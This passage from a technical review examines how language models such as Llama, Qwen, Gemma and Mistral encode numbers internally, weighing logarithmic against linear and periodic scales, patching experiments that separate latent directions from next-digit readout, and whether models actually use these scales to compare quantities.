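The base version of Llama-3-8B, which Meta had not yet trained to follow instructions, already had this spacing, with a rank correlation of 0.95. The logarithmic scale also fitted Qwen2.5-7B better at every layer tested, but less clearly. The logarithmic formula explained at most 54 per cent of the variation in any layer except the last.

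When Cacioli fitted a power law, the exponent was about 0.01 in every model, which means the spacing is nearly logarithmic. Such agreement between different models is a little suspicious. If 0.01 was the lowest value the fitting procedure allowed, the true spacing could be more compressed than logarithmic, as the PCA results for Llama 2, Pythia and GPT-2 suggest.

Cacioli checked whether the scale merely reflects the length of the numerals. The logarithmic difference explained 55 to 63 per cent of the variation beyond what the number of digits explained, while the number of digits explained 8 to 15 per cent beyond the logarithmic difference. This is good evidence against length as the main cause, though not against a code that combines length with the first digit.

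### Whether the results conflict

Cacioli sees the work of Zhu and colleagues and that of AlQuabeh and colleagues as two views of the same representation. Over a short range, a logarithmic curve is nearly straight. If the numbers from 50 to 60 lie on a logarithmic scale, a probe designed for even spacing will read 55 as about 55.2. Over the range from 1 to 1,000, such a probe will read 500 as about 900. A linear probe can therefore work well on part of a network's scale even if the scale is compressed overall.

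A compressed scale does look nearly straight over a short range, as AlQuabeh and colleagues also argue, but that doesn't reconcile these two studies. Cacioli describes Zhu and colleagues' probes as favouring a linear target over a logarithmic one, but Zhu and colleagues used only a logarithmic target. Their numbers also ran to ten digits, so the range wasn't short. The probes succeeded because the researchers had already taken the logarithm, so the result agrees with a compressed scale even without the argument about short ranges.

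The remaining disagreement is over how much of the representation the scale accounts for. In *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously*, Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues tested embeddings from several major providers. Linear models recovered the numbers with an R² of at least 0.95, yet principal components explained less than 40 per cent of the variation in the embeddings.

### What mostly round numbers cannot show

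All of Cacioli's values except 1 to 9 and 15 are multiples of 10, so the list is almost useless for detecting circles with short periods. Any two multiples of 10 fall on the same point of a circle with period 2, 5 or 10, and 120 of the 325 pairs are of this kind. Another 160 pairs combine a multiple of 10 with one of the ten other values. In these pairs, the circles add the same amount to the distance whichever multiple of 10 is used, so 7 to 20 gains as much as 7 to 700. Only the remaining 45 pairs, among 1 to 9 and 15, could show a repeating pattern in any detail.

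Circles could even make the spacing on this list look partly compressed. If we add an evenly spaced linear term of 0.01 per unit to the equal circles of periods 2, 5 and 10 from the earlier example, the distance from 1 to 2 is 2.4, almost all of it from the circles, while the distance from 500 to 700 is only 2. A researcher might conclude that the scale shrinks as numbers grow. But 10 and 20 would be only 0.1 apart, whereas on a logarithmic scale they should be about twice as far apart as 500 and 700. Publishing the distances for a few such pairs would show whether circles contribute to Cacioli's result.

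Cacioli planned to test for periodic patterns only if the other formulas explained less than 20 per cent of the variation at most layers. They always explained far more, so the test never ran. Cacioli gives the lowest value as 0.68 (in one place as a share of variation, in another as a rank correlation) and concludes that there is no evidence of leftover periodic structure. But a good fit to a smooth scale doesn't exclude circles, as the helix example showed, and nobody looked for them in the remaining variation. The results are therefore compatible with a helix whose linear part is compressed.

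The study is also a preprint by a single independent researcher. Its registered plan and public data make it easier to check than most studies. Repeating the analysis with every number from 1 to 100 would take few resources.

### Other models, other layers and ordinary text

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) used every number from 1 to 100 in *Numerosity VLM*, their study of seven image-and-text systems. They read the hidden states at layer 12 for the sentence "The number is n." and took each number's position along the first principal component. The averages mentioned earlier, 95 per cent of the variation for a logarithmic scale and 73 per cent for an even one, come from the four systems that counted objects best. In the three weaker systems, the averages were 43 per cent for the logarithmic scale and 34 per cent for the even one. CLIP, an older system that matches images to captions, was the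 only one that fitted the even scale better, but neither fit was good (37 per cent for the even scale and 17 per cent for the logarithmic).

The list includes numbers such as 49 and 52, so short periods could have appeared in these vectors, but the analysis kept only one direction and discarded most of the others in which they might have appeared. The number of digits also favours the logarithmic fit here. If a model recorded only whether a number has one digit or more, a logarithmic scale would explain 57 per cent of the variation and an even scale only 25 per cent. That distinction alone falls well short of accounting for the stronger group's 95 per cent.

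A clear scale didn't guarantee good counting. InternVL3-1B had a logarithmic fit of 84 per cent but counted worst, getting 16 per cent of answers right. All four of the stronger systems contain language models from the Qwen family, so their similar scales could also come from similar training.

Numbers may be more clearly ordered in some layers than in others. *Do Large Language Models Perceive Orderly Number Concepts as Humans?* introduces a measure called orderliness, which captures how well the arrangement of number vectors follows the number line. Orderliness was high in the early layers and then fell in two phases. In Llama 3.1, the researchers link the decline to the model mixing in information from the context and then preparing to predict the next token.

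Cacioli found the clearest logarithmic arrangement at layer 23 of 32, which seems to contradict this. The difference may arise because the test used only 26 values between 1 and 1,000, most of them far apart, so a model could lose the order of 52, 53 and 54 in its later layers without much effect on the correlations. The best PCA layers in *Number Representations in LLMs* were mostly early, between layers 1 and 8 in five of the six models.

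Models represent numbers in a less orderly way in ordinary text than in fixed sentences. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, took 5,000 samples of web text containing numbers and averaged the hidden states for each order of magnitude, from one digit to nine. In two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B, the nine averages showed no clear progression from small to large, and it took four or five directions to account for 90 per cent of the variation between them. On a straight logarithmic scale, they would lie at roughly equal intervals along one direction.

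A bent line also spans several directions, so the lack of progression is the more important finding. Bassi and Tomar also checked whether internal features of the Gemma models rise or fall steadily with magnitude. None of the 20 most informative features did at any layer they examined. The same methods found nearly one-dimensional arrangements for bracket nesting depth and for the columns of a table, so they can detect a line when one exists. Linear probes could still estimate the numbers' magnitude from new examples, with an R² of 0.54 to 0.69.

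In ordinary text, a number's size correlates with what it refers to. Many four-digit numbers are years, and many nine-digit numbers are sums of money or populations. Averaging keeps these differences, and they may outweigh the effect of magnitude. Cacioli's five sentences hold the context constant, which makes a scale easier to detect but provides less evidence about the vectors a model forms when it reads ordinary text.

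### Why common numbers might get more room

Small numbers are much more frequent than large ones, and a theory from neuroscience called efficient coding connects this with compression. Suppose a system represents numbers on a scale of fixed length L, and noise blurs every position by the same amount. Room on the scale is then limited. To transmit as much information as possible, the system should use every part of the scale equally often, since a stretch reserved for rare numbers is mostly wasted. The room for each number should therefore be proportional to its frequency. If s(n) is the position of n and p(n) its frequency, treated as a smooth function, then

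ds/dn = L · p(n).

Now let the frequency be proportional to 1/n between 1 and 1,000. The frequencies must add up to 1, so p(n) = 1/(n · ln 1000). Adding up the room from 1 to n gives

s(n) = L · ln n / ln 1000,

which is a logarithmic scale. The ranges from 1 to 10, from 10 to 100 and from 100 to 1,000 each occur equally often and each get a third of it. The step from 1 to 2 takes up 10 per cent of the scale and the step from 500 to 501 only 0.03 per cent. A fixed blur also causes errors in proportion to the number, so that 100 and 110 are as hard to tell apart as 10 and 11. This is Weber's law.

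Real frequencies don't follow 1/n exactly. Cacioli counted about 6 million whole numbers between 1 and 1,000 in web documents and found that frequency falls as 1/n^0.77. The same derivation gives positions proportional to n^0.23, so each tenfold step is 1.7 times as long as the last. In *The compositional nature of number concepts*, Pajot, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2025) counted the words for 1 to 99 in books in six languages and found a much steeper fall, close to 1/n². With their English exponent of 2.05, each tenfold step would be 9 per cent as long as the one before.

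The measured scales lie between these two predictions. Efficient coding therefore explains why a scale might be compressed, but it predicts a particular spacing only if researchers know which text to count. Cacioli argues that any exponent between 0.5 and 1.5 produces roughly logarithmic compression. In this simple version of the theory, though, an exponent of 0.5 gives a square-root scale, on which each tenfold step is 3.2 times as long as the last.

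The prediction also depends on what the system is optimised for. If the goal is to minimise the average squared error instead of transmitting the most information, the space for each number should be proportional to the cube root of its frequency. A frequency of 1/n then gives positions proportional to n^(2/3), which is only mildly compressed. Language models are trained to minimise the error in predicting the next token, and it isn't obvious that this matches either goal.

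A language model does not have a fixed amount of random noise, so Cacioli (2026), in *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise*, used the spread of each number's five hidden states around their centroid as a substitute. In people and animals, the uncertainty in an estimate typically grows in proportion to the number. In the models, the spread fell slightly as numbers grew, in proportion to n raised to a power between −0.03 and −0.05. Cacioli concludes that the models space numbers as biological number systems do but do not share their pattern of noise.

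That comparison should use an expected power of 0, not 1, for a logarithmic scale, because constant noise on that scale already produces Weber's law. An evenly spaced scale would need noise that grows in proportion to the number. The results for whole vectors are close to 0, especially after Cacioli removed the average effect of each sentence (−0.005 to −0.009).

However, the spread fell faster along the main direction of the centroids as numbers got larger. In the instruction-trained versions of Llama and Mistral, it was about a quarter as wide for 1,000 as for 1. Small numbers get more room on the scale but also scatter more within it, which undoes part of the advantage efficient coding would give them. Cacioli suggests that common numbers scatter more because they occur in more varied contexts.

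A model that recorded only how common each numeral is, and not its quantity, could also appear to have a logarithmic number line. If frequency falls as a power of n, then its logarithm falls in a straight line with the logarithm of n. To test this explanation, Cacioli chose 26 nouns whose probabilities matched those of the numbers. The distances between nouns followed their meanings (correlations of 0.41 to 0.66) and hardly followed their frequencies (0.04 to 0.17). This makes the frequency explanation less likely, but nouns differ in so many ways that their meanings could hide an effect of frequency that would be visible among numbers.

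A better test would use numbers that are more common than slightly smaller ones. Pajot and colleagues found that people write 36 more often than 34 in all six languages. If position depends on frequency, 36 should lie closer to the small end of the scale than 34 does.

Pajot and colleagues also ask where the number frequencies come from. Earlier work had concluded that the environment and the notation can't fully explain them, and that the way people think about numbers, including Weber's law, must contribute. If so, a model that learns compression from these frequencies has partly learned it from human thinking, and its resemblance to people is not independent evidence that efficient systems compress numbers.

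### Number frequencies in four training corpora

Comparing models trained on different texts tests the link with frequency more directly. In a 2026 workshop paper, *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues counted how often each whole number from 0 to 10,000 appears in four documented training corpora and fitted a power law to each corpus. They then used PCA to estimate how compressed the number line is in nine base models trained on these corpora. Models trained on corpora where large numbers were less rare had less compressed scales, as efficient coding predicts.

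Nine models trained on four corpora provide only four different frequency distributions. Even if the four corpora fell in the predicted order, chance alone would produce that order one time in 24. A corpus with many large numbers may also contain more code, tables or scientific text, which could teach a model to separate large numbers regardless of how often each one occurs. Models trained on the same corpus often share a tokenizer and a design too. Awad and colleagues therefore describe their evidence as correlational, and Cacioli acknowledges the same limit.

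To separate frequency from these other influences, researchers would have to change how often numbers appear in the training text and retrain the network. For example, they could repeat sentences containing numbers between 400 and 600 until those numbers were ten times as common, without changing the rest of the text. Efficient coding predicts that the scale would stretch between 400 and 600. If the spacing depends instead on which contexts the numbers share, repetition should change it much less, because the contexts would stay the same.

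## Whether the geometry belongs to the number or to the next digit

A scale that researchers measure just before a model answers may reflect the digit the model is about to write rather than the number it has computed. Juan and colleagues studied Gemma4-12B-it, which writes one digit at a time, so the answers 52 and 53 both start with the token 5. To choose a token, the model multiplies the final hidden state by a stored output vector for each candidate and favours the highest score. For every result from 50 to 59, the hidden state must give 5 a high score, and this requirement alone can make the ten hidden states similar.

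Hidden states that encode only the next digit could easily be mistaken for a number line. Suppose they recorded only the first digit of each result from 10 to 99, and placed any two different digits equally far apart. The distances between them would still have a Spearman correlation of 0.50 with the numerical differences. If the states instead placed the digits in order, the correlation would be close to 1.

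Comparisons between tasks have the same weakness. Additions and subtractions, whether typed or shown in a picture, all end in one of the same ten digits. Their tables of distances would agree perfectly even if each hidden state encoded only the next digit. The shared geometry may therefore belong to the readout, the step from hidden state to token.

### The same nine numbers in different tasks

Hu and colleagues read the hidden state at the number itself instead of just before an answer. At that point, three of their four models, GPT-2 and two versions of Qwen2.5, are predicting whatever follows the number, such as "apples", and not the number's own digit. The fourth, BERT, learns to fill in missing words. Its output at the position of a number such as 3 is a guess at the word in that position, so the worry still applies.

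To compare two tasks, the researchers used Procrustes analysis, which shifts, rotates and rescales one set of vectors to bring it as close as possible to another. The misfit is the sum of the squared distances that remain. It averaged 0.010 between tasks and rose to between 0.077 and 0.273 when they shuffled the number labels. The numbers 1 to 9 therefore have nearly the same relative layout in each task.

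However, the layouts lie along different directions. In Qwen2.5-Math, the main directions of variation in one task usually accounted for less than 20 per cent of the variation in another. The figure was 36 to 42 per cent between the tasks of naming the number before and naming the number after. Part of this separation may come from wording. Each task had its own sentences, and Hu and colleagues measured the overlap on individual vectors, which vary with the sentence as well as the number. Comparing two sets of sentences for the same task would show how much separation wording alone produces.

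The layout also changed somewhat between tasks. In Qwen2.5-Math, the size effect appeared in sentences that named a larger number or the next number, but not in those that named a smaller number or the previous one.

### How much nine values can show

The results with shuffled labels suggest how the vectors are laid out. Assume that both sets of vectors have a total size of 1, as common software ensures. If the nine numbers lay evenly along a straight line, shuffling them would produce an average misfit of 0.875. If they were all equally far apart, shuffling would make no difference and the misfit would be 0. The observed misfits, 0.077 to 0.273, are much closer to the equal-distance case. On that assumption, the nine vectors differ mostly in ways unrelated to order, and the number line is a weaker pattern on top of those differences. This is compatible with the strong distance effect in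 the same data, because adding a constant to every distance doesn't change a correlation.

A fitted rotation can also make two layouts look more alike than they are. Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues (2023) explain in *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* that the rotation can overfit when there are few points in many dimensions. In their analysis, halving the error takes about four times as many points. Shuffling accounts for the overfitting, since the shuffled fits have the same freedom, but it doesn't test whether the rotation would put a tenth number in the right place.

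Using a method based on canonical correlation analysis, Hu and colleagues also found correlations of about 0.80 to 0.90 between most tasks. These correlations are little evidence about distance. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018) explains that the method is unaffected by any invertible linear change, including one that stretches some directions more than others. Suppose one axis represents a number's size and another represents whether it is even. Stretching the second axis tenfold would leave the score unchanged, but could put 2 closer to 8 than to 3.

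Every task also contained the same tokens. The embedding of 3 is the same in a sentence about apples as in a sum, so it may contribute the same arrangement to both. The low overlap suggests that the models don't carry the embeddings forward unchanged. Number words would be a better test, because "three" and 3 are different tokens. In a t-SNE plot, digits and words occupied separate regions with a similar order, but such a plot doesn't measure distances. The numbers 1 to 9 also can't separate a value from a digit, because each is written with one digit.

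### Directions that control an answer

Two-digit results can show whether the geometry belongs to the number or to the next digit, because 52 and 57 are different numbers that begin with the same digit. Juan and colleagues used all 5,050 additions of whole numbers with results up to 99, and all 5,050 subtractions of whole numbers up to 99 with results of zero or more. They gave Gemma each problem as typed text and as a picture of the same characters, and compared the two formats on the problems it answered correctly in both.

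The hidden state has 3,840 entries. To find the part that controls the answer, they used the optimisation method that Feucht and colleagues applied to months. Given 17 + 14 = 31 and 17 + 35 = 52, for example, the method replaces the first hidden state's coordinates along a few directions with the second's, leaving everything else unchanged. It adjusts the directions until the model writes 52 instead of 31. With 22 directions, the model wrote the complete intended answer for 69 to 86 per cent of test pairs, depending on the operation and format.

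They next tested whether directions learned in one format control answers in the other. Their measure of recovery is

(R − C) / (N − C),

where R is the success rate with the reused directions, N is the rate with directions learned in the format being tested, and C is the rate with random directions. When the operation stayed the same and only the format changed, recovery averaged 53.2 per cent. Between addition and subtraction in the same format, it was 77.3 per cent. Gemma therefore represents typed and pictured results along partly different directions.

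The researchers then took the change that turns one typed answer into another, rotated it, and added it to the hidden state for a picture. They did the same from pictures to text. Rotation raised recovery to 71.8 per cent, and also scaling every direction by the same factor raised it to 91.4 per cent. Random rotations failed almost completely. A linear map that could stretch each direction by a different amount reached 96.3 per cent, only slightly better. RSA would have missed the difference in direction because it ignores rotations.

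A rotation with one change of scale keeps all distances in proportion, so typed and pictured results must have similar relative distances, though the absolute distances differ. For addition, the fitted scale was 0.64 from text to pictures and 1.28 in the other direction. The product of these scales would be 1 if the match were exact, but it is 0.82 because a least-squares fit shrinks the scale when the match is imperfect. If the shrinkage is equal in both directions, distances between results are about 0.7 times as large for pictures as for text.

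Shared geometry in rotated coordinates isn't specific to numbers. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports fitting a rotation between pairs of language models from different families on 6,000 words, and using it to carry vectors for 300 other words from one model into the other. Pushing a model towards a word also raises the probability of related words. With the rotated vectors, the pattern of these side effects correlated at 0.78 with the pattern from the receiving model's own vectors, compared with 0.85 for vectors carried by the best linear map. A rotation that fits well therefore doesn't establish that a set of vectors represents quantity.

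### Taking out the next digit

To test whether the geometry belongs to the number or to the next digit, Juan and colleagues compared the 22 directions with Gemma's output vectors for the ten digits. Adding the same amount to all ten scores doesn't change which digit scores highest, so only the differences between the output vectors matter, and these span nine dimensions. They divided the 22 directions into nine readout directions, which contain all the overlap with those differences, and 13 latent directions perpendicular to those nine.

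The readout directions control which digit Gemma writes next. Swapping only these nine directions changed the first digit as intended with a probability of 94.7 per cent, compared with 14.0 per cent for swapping only the other 13. When the researchers removed the digit differences from the 22 directions, the success rate for complete answers fell below 1 per cent in every condition. Removing nine random dimensions instead left it between 34 and 79 per cent.

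For 20 of the 100 values, they then measured the distances between centroids in the latent directions under each of the four conditions, and correlated each condition's distances with those of the others. The average correlation was 0.765, compared with 0.545 for random sets of 13 directions that were also at right angles to the readout.

In another test, the researchers fitted a rotation and scale between two conditions using 80 values, then used this fit to map the centroids of the other 20 from the first condition to the second. The nearest centroid in the second condition belonged to the right number 75.5 per cent of the time, compared with 38.3 per cent for random directions and 5 per cent for guessing. Although the fit excluded these 20 values, the researchers had used them to find the 22 directions.

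The latent directions contain a consistent arrangement of numbers, so the shared geometry can't come only from the next digit. But the scores for random directions mean that much of the arrangement is spread through the hidden state and not confined to the part that controls answers. The random scores may understate how widely it is spread, because the squared length of a vector projected onto 13 random directions typically differs from its average by about 39 per cent. This distortion could explain some of the gap between 0.545 and 0.765.

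### Changing the digit after the next one

The latent directions have little effect on the next digit, so Juan and colleagues tested whether they affect the digit after that. They changed the hidden state for a problem such as 17 + 14 by taking the readout directions from a problem whose answer is 52 and the latent directions from one whose answer is 57. Both answers begin with 5, so they differ only in the second digit.

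Gemma wrote the number from the latent directions (57 in this example) in 69.2 per cent of cases and the number from the readout directions in 3.7 per cent. When both parts came from the same number, it wrote that number in 79.9 per cent of cases. The probability of the first digit hardly changed, at 0.963 with matching parts and 0.965 with conflicting ones. In separate trials, the researchers supplied the shared first digit and examined the model's choice of the next one. The digit from the latent directions ranked highest in 77.6 per cent of cases.

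The change reaches the second digit through attention, which the model uses to access information from earlier positions as it writes that digit. At layer 44 of this step, the edit had hardly moved the hidden state in the direction that separates a 7 from a 2. At layer 45, once attention could access the edited position, the cosine between the edit's effect and the natural change rose from 0.11 to 0.72.

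Juan and colleagues conclude that Gemma computes the whole result and stores it for later. But the information about the result could be a by-product of choosing the first digit. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes between features that a model computes for later tokens and features that it needs now but that also happen to be useful later. In GPT-2, the evidence favoured the by-product explanation, although preparation for later tokens seemed to matter more in larger models. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) also favours the by-product explanation in Gemma 2.

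To write the 5 in 17 + 35 = 52, for example, a model has to establish that 7 + 5 produces a carry, and it may work out the 2 in the process. The intervention shows that Gemma uses the information for the second digit, but it doesn't show why the information is there.

### Numbers that never reach the output

Models can also represent numbers that they don't write. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama computes an ordinary sum to answer questions about months. The name of a month doesn't contain that sum, so the next token can't explain why the model represents it. Even when Llama answered questions such as "twenty months after October" incorrectly, copying the relevant directions into an addition prompt produced the correct sum (here, 20 + 10 = 30) in 63 per cent of cases.

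Sun and colleagues decoded both the digit a model was about to write and the correct digit from its hidden states, even when the two differed. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) reports a similar result for counting. Llama-3.2-1B outputs 8 when asked how many times "apple" appears in a list that repeats it ten times, yet linear probes recovered the correct count from every layer after the embeddings, with an R² above 0.99. The probes used only 13 lists, with 3 to 15 repetitions, and longer lists make longer prompts, so the probes may have detected prompt length rather than a count.

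### One number or two digits

Removing the next digit does not rule out every explanation based on digits. The latent directions might encode the tens digit and the units digit separately, without representing 57 as a single quantity.

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds in several models. In one example, they replaced the units group's activity during 347 + 231 = 578 with its activity during 261 + 512 = 773, which should change the answer to 573. In Llama 3 8B, such replacements made the intended combination of digits the model's top answer in 51 per cent of cases for units, 33 per cent for tens and 68.5 per cent for hundreds. Llama writes each of these answers as a single token, so the separate groups can't result from writing digits one at a time. But the main experiments used only sums without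 carries, in which each digit depends only on its own column.

Gemma's answers can also mix two numbers. Juan and colleagues took the readout directions from one number, such as 52, and the latent directions from another that differed in both digits, such as 67. In 51.6 per cent of cases, Gemma answered with the tens digit of the first and the units digit of the second, here 57. A separate code for the units digit would explain this, but so would a representation of 67 as a whole, if the model retrieved only the 7 after writing 5.

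If the latent directions encoded only the units digit, numbers such as 27 and 67 would coincide, and the retrieval test, which uses 20 randomly chosen values, would succeed only about 45 per cent of the time. The actual rate was 75.5 per cent, so the directions must also carry information about the tens. They don't have to form a single scale, because separate codes for the tens and units would together identify every number from 0 to 99.

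In the copying task of Juan and colleagues, the latent directions identified repeated numbers at least as well as arithmetic results. With one prompt per value on each side, retrieval was 65.1 per cent from repetition to arithmetic and 57.9 per cent between kinds of arithmetic. These directions may therefore represent all of whatever number the model is about to write, rather than only its next digit. They could still represent the coming text, however.

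### Periodic directions and a second model

Juan and colleagues ranked Gemma's 22 directions by how closely they aligned with periodic patterns and swapped only the top 11. This recovered 23 per cent of the full effect. If Gemma represented results only on circles, as the helix account suggests, the most periodic directions should have been enough to control the answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the top 11 of 16 directions recovered 84 per cent.

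Gemma evidently needs more than these periodic directions, but the result isn't evidence for a straight number line either. Its 11 least periodic directions recovered only about 7 per cent, so neither half works well alone. The two models also write numbers differently. Llama can output a two-digit result as one token, while Gemma has to keep the second digit available until the next step, which might require a different arrangement.

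The researchers repeated the main tests on Ministral-3-14B, a Mistral AI model that also accepts images. They used 32 directions and separated out the nine for the readout, leaving 23. In these 23, distances correlated at 0.854 between conditions, against 0.605 for random directions. Retrieval was 93 per cent, though random directions also reached 72 per cent.

Swapping the latent directions redirected the second digit in only 38.9 per cent of cases in Ministral, about half the rate in Gemma. When both parts of the change came from the same number, the intended second digit also ranked first in only 38.9 per cent of cases. The result is therefore weaker because the 32 directions have little effect on Ministral's answers, not because the latent part in particular fails. The replication makes it less likely that the delayed effect is specific to Gemma.

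### Whether the distances follow the values

The correlation of 0.765 compares the distances in one condition with those in another, not with numerical differences. A model could scatter the numbers from 0 to 99 at random and use the same arrangement for sums, subtractions and pictures. The correlation would then be 1, and retrieval would be perfect, even if 52 lay closer to 90 than to 53. These results are good evidence that Gemma represents which number it has computed, but they don't establish that it arranges numbers along a number line.

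A further test does concern neighbouring numbers. Juan and colleagues fitted one rotation, G, that moves the vector for each typed sum as close as possible to the vector for the next higher result. After they aligned the four conditions, G moved unseen values nearest to the correct successor in 65 to 70 per cent of cases, including for subtractions and pictures. If G worked perfectly, and u(n) is the vector for n, then

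‖u(m + 1) − u(n + 1)‖ = ‖G(u(m) − u(n))‖ = ‖u(m) − u(n)‖.

If the same distance-preserving map took every number to its successor, the distance from 49 to 52 would equal the distance from 50 to 53. Distance would then depend only on numerical difference, which rules out logarithmic compression, but it wouldn't have to grow with that difference. For example, rotating a circle with period 10 by one step takes every number to its successor, yet 52 and 62 fall on the same point.

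A digit code could pass this test too, because a rotation that advances the units digit and leaves the tens digit unchanged gives the right successor for nine numbers out of ten. Juan and colleagues also used all 22 directions, including the readout directions, and the rotation became less accurate when they applied it repeatedly.

The data already include the distances that could settle the question. In the latent directions, researchers could compare the distances from 49 to 48 and 50 to detect separate digit codes, and those from 52 to 53 and 62 to check that close numbers lie close together. Correlating the full table of distances with numerical difference would then measure how much of a number line remains without the next digit.

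## Whether models use the scale they have

To show that a model uses its scale, researchers have to move a hidden state along the scale and find that the model's answers change to match. For example, if they move the hidden state for 52 to the position for 90, the model's answer to whether the number is larger than 70 should change from no to yes. The model should also get most comparisons right when the hidden state isn't moved. Both results should hold for notations and ranges other than the ones used to find the scale, because otherwise the model may only have learned to handle one kind of question.

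### Similar scales, different comparisons

Cacioli asked three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each (Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2.5) which of two quantities was larger when the two were written in different formats, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". All three space numbers roughly logarithmically. If they compare quantities by position on that scale, their accuracy should depend on the ratio between the quantities.

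Llama's accuracy depended on the ratio between the two quantities it compared. Cacioli estimates that Llama can reliably tell which is larger once they differ by about 20 per cent, which is within the human range of 10 to 25 per cent. The estimate is rough, with a confidence interval from 4 to 36 per cent. Qwen's threshold was 18 per cent, with an even wider interval. Mistral's was 53 per cent, and the difference between the quantities predicted its answers better than their ratio did. Models with similar scales can therefore compare quantities differently.

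Mistral was only slightly less accurate overall, at 74.8 per cent, than Llama at 78.5 and Qwen at 83.9. Its score of exactly 50 per cent on plain numerals is doubtful, because elsewhere in the same paper Cacioli reports that Llama and Mistral were 97.6 and 99.4 per cent accurate on plain numerals. Accuracy was also 50 per cent before Cacioli labelled the options A and B, because the answers depended on the order of the options. A score at chance may therefore come from the form of the question and not from a missing link between the scale and the answer.

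### Quantities with units

Llama and Mistral also scored at chance when Cacioli asked which of two durations or distances was larger, even though their vectors for durations and distances follow logarithmic scales about as clearly as their number vectors do. The difficulty may be converting units. Vectors for equal quantities in different units, such as 120 seconds and 2 minutes, were less similar than vectors for different quantities in the same unit. Cacioli had planned to switch to a single unit if this happened, but did not.

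*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) suggests how models handle such questions. To compare 5 kilometres with 300 metres, a model can compare the numbers and the units separately and add the results:

log(5,000/300) = log(5/300) + log(1,000/1).

With natural logarithms, this gives −4.1 + 6.9 = 2.8. The total is positive, so 5 kilometres is longer. The researchers looked for hidden-state directions that represent each of these two differences and swapped the values along them between questions. This steered the models' answers more strongly than doing the same with the directions that represent the total size of each quantity.

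Models therefore seem to use logarithmic differences without placing both quantities on a single scale. A model that gave too much weight to the numbers and too little to the units could get the answer wrong even if it represented both well.

### Pushing hidden states along the scale

Cacioli also tested directly whether the scale affects comparisons. Cacioli used a linear probe for the logarithm of a number's value to find a direction that represents magnitude, then shifted the hidden states along it in 200 comparison questions, at four strengths, and measured how much the answer probabilities changed. As a control, Cacioli shifted the hidden states in ten random directions to see how much any disturbance would change the probabilities.

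The first version of the experiment used plain numerals and failed. Cacioli attributes this to the models' near-perfect accuracy, which left little room for a push to change anything. The second version used quantities in different formats. In that version, a push along the scale had 4.1 times the effect of a random push at Llama's layer 5, but only 1.2 times at layer 23.

The contrast was weaker in Mistral, with ratios of 2.9 at layer 13 and 2.3 at layer 22. Even at Llama's layer 5, the probabilities changed by only 2.8 percentage points on average, although stronger pushes had larger effects. A push that moved a quantity far enough along a scale the model used should reverse many answers.

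Cacioli cautions that many other directions would have fitted the 26 values equally well, and that the late layers might spread magnitude over several sets of directions, which pushing along a single direction wouldn't detect.

### Why a late layer can keep an order it no longer needs

The hidden state at a number's position can affect a later answer only if later positions read it through attention. If attention copies both quantities to the end of the question at layer 15 and the model compares them there, changing the number's hidden state at layer 23 is too late to affect the comparison. The order can still be present in that hidden state at layer 23, because earlier contents remain in the vector unless a later layer cancels them.

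Zhu and colleagues observed such a handover in Mistral-7B when it added four-digit numbers. They replaced individual hidden states with those from a sum in which the first number was 9999. Before layer 14, replacing the hidden states at the digits changed the answer greatly, while replacing the one at the end of the question had little effect. After layer 20, the reverse was true. The values could also be read at most positions between the digits and the end of the question, but changing the hidden states there had almost no effect. Cacioli cites this last finding as evidence that late layers don't use the values they contain, but it concerns positions in the text. The change between layers 14 and 20 does support a similar conclusion for addition.

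Cacioli suggests that a late arrangement may help the model predict text that goes with small or large numbers, which would make it useful even if it plays no part in comparisons.

Even in early layers, a model may use only part of the information that a probe can extract. Mistral tokenizes 5678 as four separate digits, and a probe at the last digit can estimate the value of the whole number. In one example, Zhu and colleagues replaced the layer 8 hidden state at that digit with the corresponding one from 9999. The answer to 5678 + 1234 changed from 6912 to 6913, as if only the 8 had become a 9. If Mistral used the whole value from that position, the answer should have changed to 11233. Replacing the hidden state at the 6 gave 7212, the answer to 5978 + 1234. Mistral evidently used a single digit from each position, not the whole-number value that a probe could find there.

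### Better probes than answers

Models may fail to use information about size even when a question requires it. Yuchi, Du and Eisner tested this with questions that mix two notations, such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), they compare the answers of seven open models with those of a linear classifier that reads the models' hidden states at the end of the question. All the models could compare numbers perfectly when both were in the same notation. With mixed notation, their accuracies in per cent were:

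| Model | Answers after one example | Linear classifier | Answers after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 50.0 | 96.4 | 95.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.8 | 98.4 | 94.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 53.4 | 93.5 | 87.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 57.8 | 95.6 | 86.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 64.2 | 97.4 | 84.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.0 | 98.9 | 96.2 |

The first two columns aren't directly comparable, because the classifier learned from 8,000 labelled pairs while the models had seen only one example. When Yuchi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the same 8,000 pairs, their average accuracy rose from 57 to 92 per cent. So these models don't reliably use the information by default, but they can learn to with a little training.

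Some of the failures had nothing to do with number. Llama 2 always chose the option in the same position as the correct answer in the example. When the researchers swapped the two numbers in the example, its choices swapped too. Giving it more examples, with the right answer in alternating positions, removed this bias.

The classifier's success doesn't prove that a model has made the comparison. If the hidden state contains log a and log b along two directions, a linear classifier can do the subtraction itself. Yuchi and colleagues have some evidence that at least four of the models do more than store the two values. When they estimated each number's size with a probe and compared the estimates, they did no better than guessing on pairs less than about 15 per cent apart. In those four models, the classifier did much better on such pairs.

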